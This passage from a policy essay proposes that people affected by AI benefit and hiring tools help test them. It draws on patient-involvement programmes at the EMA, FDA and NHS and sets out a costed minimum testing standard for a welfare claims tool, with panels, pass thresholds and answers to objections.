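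The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has better figures. It invites one or two patients to comment on some companies' plans for clinical trials. *The Added Value of Patient Engagement in Early Dialogue at EMA* (Murphy, Bere and colleagues, 2022) reports on 371 surveys that staff completed about these cases. Patients' comments changed the agency's final advice in 20% of cases and prompted further reflection in 52%. In nine out of ten cases where the advice stayed the same, the patient had agreed with the plan, so the 20% doesn't mean that staff ignored the other patients. But the staff were judging their own agency's programme, and the patients had to read complex documents in English.

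Other committees have taken less notice. *Necessity under construction* describes a Dutch committee meeting about whether to pay for an expensive drug. A patient representative argued that the decision was a matter of justice, but the committee never mentioned the argument.

Patients can also push for a decision that the data do not support. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, although its advisers had voted 7 to 3 against it because there was too little evidence that it worked. Hundreds of patients, carers and advocates had attended the advisers' meeting. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process* reports that many people thought the patient campaign had heavily influenced the approval. Patients know which benefits matter to them, but their testimony cannot show that a drug produces those benefits. Claimants'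 testimony likewise cannot show that a model's error rates are equal across groups.

### Decision Subject Representatives

Lenhart's June 2026 memo proposes a similar programme for AI that helps make important decisions about people. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying, would hire Decision Subject Representatives as temporary employees. They would advise on issues such as acceptable error rates, how to test a system and what counts as a reportable incident. Agencies could recruit them through community groups. For hiring software, agencies might ask job centres and libraries to suggest people who have looked for work through such systems.

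The second part concerns technical standards. NIST has begun writing "zero drafts", early texts it develops with outside groups and then submits to standards bodies. The first two cover testing and documentation in general, which Lenhart considers too broad for decision subjects to add much, so representatives would join when NIST turns to particular uses, such as hiring or education. Congress could also add the programme to future AI laws, and Lenhart supplies draft wording based on the 2012 drug law.

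Government purchasing and standard-setting are good places to start, because a company that changes its product for the government may sell the same version to everyone else. The proposal also calls for evaluating how much the representatives influence final decisions. Patients at the FDA have complained that they cannot see what influence they have. Lenhart expects the extra oversight and support to be minimal but gives no cost estimate.

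The draft law would require an agency only to "solicit the views" of decision subjects, so the agency could disregard those views and buy the system anyway. A few advisers at GSA would have no direct say over state agencies. If GSA copied the FDA's eligibility rules, a refugee without citizenship could not advise on an asylum tool. The draft's conflict-of-interest rule covers representatives' own financial interests in AI companies but not donations to their organisations, the same gap that Kanter and Mankowitz found at the FDA.

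### A workshop before access to NHS data

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, designed a process in which developers must hear from patients to get access to medical scans. The NHS planned to collect the scans in a National Medical Imaging Platform for training and testing AI. The institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) proposed that applicants should first assess how their project could affect people.

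The development team spends three to five hours describing the best and worst outcomes, who might be harmed and how to prevent that harm. If the data access committee finds the answers serious enough, the NHS holds a workshop modelled on a citizens' jury, where patients and members of the public question the project. An NHS rapporteur writes an account that the participants can check. The developers then revise their assessment, and the committee reads both documents before deciding whether to release the scans.

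The committee has a separate account of what patients said, so it does not have to rely on the developers' version. It can also refuse access to the data, which makes the process something like a release gate. The NHS Transformation Directorate said the assessment was being trialled for access to national imaging data, including a collection of Covid-19 chest scans.

However, participants have no vote, and they may discuss possible harms without trying the system. The committee may not be well suited to the job either, since the Ada Lovelace Institute cites evidence that such committees spend most of their time on privacy. A developer with enough scans from elsewhere can avoid the process. According to the Institute's *NMIP algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), the NHS would publish only successful assessments unless the applicant chose otherwise, so the public would learn less about the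 projects that most worried the committee.

### Contracts, panels and independent testers

A public body can also make testing a condition of its purchase contracts. The contract could require the supplier to report error rates for each affected group and let the buyer repeat the tests. The buyer could withhold the final payment until the system passes. Upturn, an American nonprofit, urged the government to make federal agencies test for discrimination. It pointed out that testing had already revealed ways to reduce large racial disparities in the models that select people for tax audits.

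American lenders have tested their credit models for discrimination for years. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on interviews with 35 lawyers, engineers, regulators and outside specialists, calls the lenders' programmes the longest-running in algorithmic fairness. These programmes show that companies can routinely compare groups, though the comparisons do not require any borrower to take part. Contracts with suppliers cannot require testing of systems built in-house, such as Amsterdam's Smart Check.

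Standing paid panels would save agencies from finding new testers for every project. The European Medicines Agency keeps a register of more than 500 individuals and 180 organisations, and contacts people when a suitable case comes up. A city could do the same with claimants, and share the panel with its housing and health services. The main difficulties would be keeping in touch with people whose addresses change often and replacing those who leave. An agency that runs its own panel may also stop inviting members who cause trouble, so an outside organisation should hold the register.

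Independent testers can examine a system without depending on its developer for future work. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that AI companies mostly evaluate their own systems or choose who does, and proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. A public body can plan large tests with people. NIST designed its field tests for several thousand participants, as a NIST speaker explained in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). But a national tester would not know how long a particular benefits office takes to answer its phone, so it would have to run part of the trial with that office's letters, staff and helpline.

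### A minimum standard for a benefits tool

These designs can be combined. Suppose an agency receives 200,000 claims a year and wants a tool that checks documents, flags doubtful claims for staff and drafts decision letters. The numbers below are assumptions, and another agency could reasonably choose different ones.

The standard applies to any tool whose output could delay, reduce or stop a payment, or start an investigation, even if an employee makes the final decision. It also covers live pilots. A tool that plans staff holidays is exempt.

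The public audit office appoints a panel of nine: five current or recent claimants, two welfare advisers, a statistician and a lawyer. The members declare their own interests and the funding of any organisation they are active in. Before testing starts, they publish an opinion on whether the agency should use such a tool at all.

Local organisations then recruit 15 people from each of six groups: people with no fixed address, people with irregular earnings, people who speak little of the local language, people who read poorly, disabled people who use aids such as screen readers, and people without reliable internet access. Someone who belongs to two groups counts in only one, so the test always has 90 participants. Participants make an invented claim, report a change in earnings, and read a letter with a planted error. They may phone the helpline, because it is part of the system they would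 have to rely on.

The agency runs a silent test on past claims to measure how often the tool wrongly flags honest claimants. Experts recheck 600 randomly chosen claims from each group and 600 from other claimants, including claims the tool cleared. Where records don't show who belongs to a group, such as people who read poorly, the agency has to ask a sample of claimants.

| Check | Pass level |
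|---|---|
| Making a claim and reporting earnings | No remaining fault that could stop an eligible person from being paid |
| Finding the error in the letter and challenging it | At least 72 of 90 people succeed, including at least 9 of 15 in every group |
| Wrongly flagging honest claimants | No group's false positive rate is more than 1.5 times that of other claimants |

One blocked claimant is enough to fail the first check. The second is demanding. Only 3 of 20 people succeeded in the invented letter test described earlier, and many agencies would therefore have to write a plainer letter or offer more help by phone. If 80% of a group could do the task, fewer than nine of 15 testers would succeed only about 2% of the time, compared with about 70% of the time if only half of the group could do it.

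A fair tool could quite easily fail the third check by chance. Suppose that about 550 of the 600 claims in each sample are honest and that the tool wrongly flags 4% of honest claimants in general. If it wrongly flagged 8% in one group, the measured ratio would exceed 1.5 nearly 90% of the time. But the ratio would also exceed 1.5 about 9% of the time for a group whose true rate was 4%, and there are six groups to check. A high ratio should therefore delay the release while experts check a second, larger sample, and block the release if the ratio is still high.

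The panel can choose a different measure of fairness before it sees any results. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) describes a way to prepare people to make that choice. Researchers explained a simple model in everyday language and asked participants what fairness meant to them. The researchers then used cards to explain eight existing measures, helped participants turn their ideas into criteria, and showed them how the model performed.

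If the tool fails a check, the panel can stop the release until the agency has fixed the problem and repeated that part of the test with new people or records. The minister can overrule the panel, which leaves the final say with elected politicians, but must publish signed reasons 30 days before launch. The panel cannot approve a release unless at least three claimants are present, because reserved seats can stay empty. For example, FDA drug committees must by law include a consumer representative, but the cancer committee's seat was vacant on both its May 2025 and April 2026 rosters.

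Before launch, the audit office publishes the tool's purpose, the number of testers in each group, the error rates, the faults found and any objections from panel members. It leaves out names, as well as details that would help someone cheat, such as the exact threshold for a flag.

The agency also keeps the 4,200 rechecked claims as a reference set, hidden from the tool's developers. Because experts have already judged these claims, a program can score each new version in minutes. The agency repeats the full test after two years, the interval the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends, or sooner if it changes the tool's purpose, data or threshold. It also repeats the test if successful appeals from one group jump. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, note that challenges to individual decisions can reveal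 systemic errors.

### What the standard would cost

The estimate assumes that three of the six groups need a second round of 15 people, which makes 135 sessions in all.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 135 at £470 each: £60 fee, £90 for travel, childcare and interpreters, and 8 staff hours at £40 | £63,450 |
| Recruitment | £3,000 per group to local organisations | £18,000 |
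| Rechecking claims | 4,200 at half an hour each, at £40 an hour | £84,000 |
| Panel | 9 members for 10 days at £250 a day | £22,500 |
| Test website, analysis and report | Fixed sum | £40,000 |
| Total | | £227,950 |

The test would cost about £1.14 for each claim the agency receives in a year. If it prevented one fault that would have affected 1% of claimants, or 2,000 people, it would cost £114 per person spared, which is a fifth of the average Universal Credit advance.

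Rechecking is the least certain cost. If rechecking each claim took two hours instead of half an hour, the total would rise to about £480,000. Even under the original assumptions, an office with 5,000 claims a year would pay about £46 per claim. Small offices that use the same tool should therefore share one test of the model and pay separately only for sessions with their own letters and helpline.

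### Objections to the standard

Testing delays good tools as well as bad ones. If a tool would speed up payment for 500 eligible people each week, a twelve-week test would keep 6,000 people waiting longer than necessary. An agency can avoid most of this harm by letting the tool approve straightforward claims during the test while staff handle the rest as before. In an emergency like the start of the pandemic, an agency may need to launch a tool before testing it. Upturn warned that a draft of the 2024 federal rules gave agencies too much freedom to waive the rules' safeguards, so any exemption should be public and expire after, say, three months. Testing would still cause some delay, which would be a real loss if the tool turned out to be harmless.

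Panel members may gradually come to think like officials as they learn the jargon, get to know the staff and perhaps want to be invited back. *HTA decision-making for drugs for rare diseases*, which compares how countries decide whether to pay for treatments, makes the related point that permanent patient members speak for patients in general, since they rarely have the disease under discussion. Germany also appoints patients with relevant experience for a single review. Similarly, the standard uses new testers to produce the results and experienced members to judge them. Fixed terms would help too, although replacing everyone at once would remove the people who can tell when an agency is avoiding a question.

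Some groups are too small to sample. If only 40 claimants a year are deaf and use a foreign sign language, the agency can't calculate a useful error rate for them, and it might struggle to find even three testers. It could still ask one or two people to try the system, and have a trained employee review every unfavourable decision in the group. Even reviewing all 40 claims, at half an hour each, would take only 20 hours and cost £800. The agency could then protect these claimants without claiming that the tool has passed a test for them. This works only if the agency knows who belongs to the group, so the claim form needs to give claimants a simple way to ask for a person.

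Software companies may update their models every few weeks, far faster than anyone can recruit 90 people to test them. The agency should therefore control when an update takes effect and be able to return to the previous version. It should not use a tool that can stop someone's benefit if the supplier will not agree to this. Automatic checks and simulated users can catch many new faults, but they should compare each version with the last one that people fully tested, as well as the one before it, because five updates that each change 1% of decisions could together change 5%. The standard could require the full test once 2% of decisions in the reference set, or 84 claims, had changed.

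The hardest objection to such testing is that some tools have a harmful purpose. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) warns that participation can lend legitimacy to a process that further disenfranchises the people it is supposed to represent. If a government wants fewer people to receive a grant, as the South African judge concluded was the case, claimants who test its software might help it refuse eligible people more smoothly.

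The panel's opinion on the tool's purpose partly addresses this problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) likewise urges American states to decide whether a system is appropriate before they discuss how to introduce it. A published opinion against the tool would make it harder for the agency to present later testing as consent. But the minister could still overrule the panel, and the tool might then pass every check. Claimants' organisations may reasonably refuse to take part at that point, and the agency should have to publish their refusal and reasons alongside the test results.
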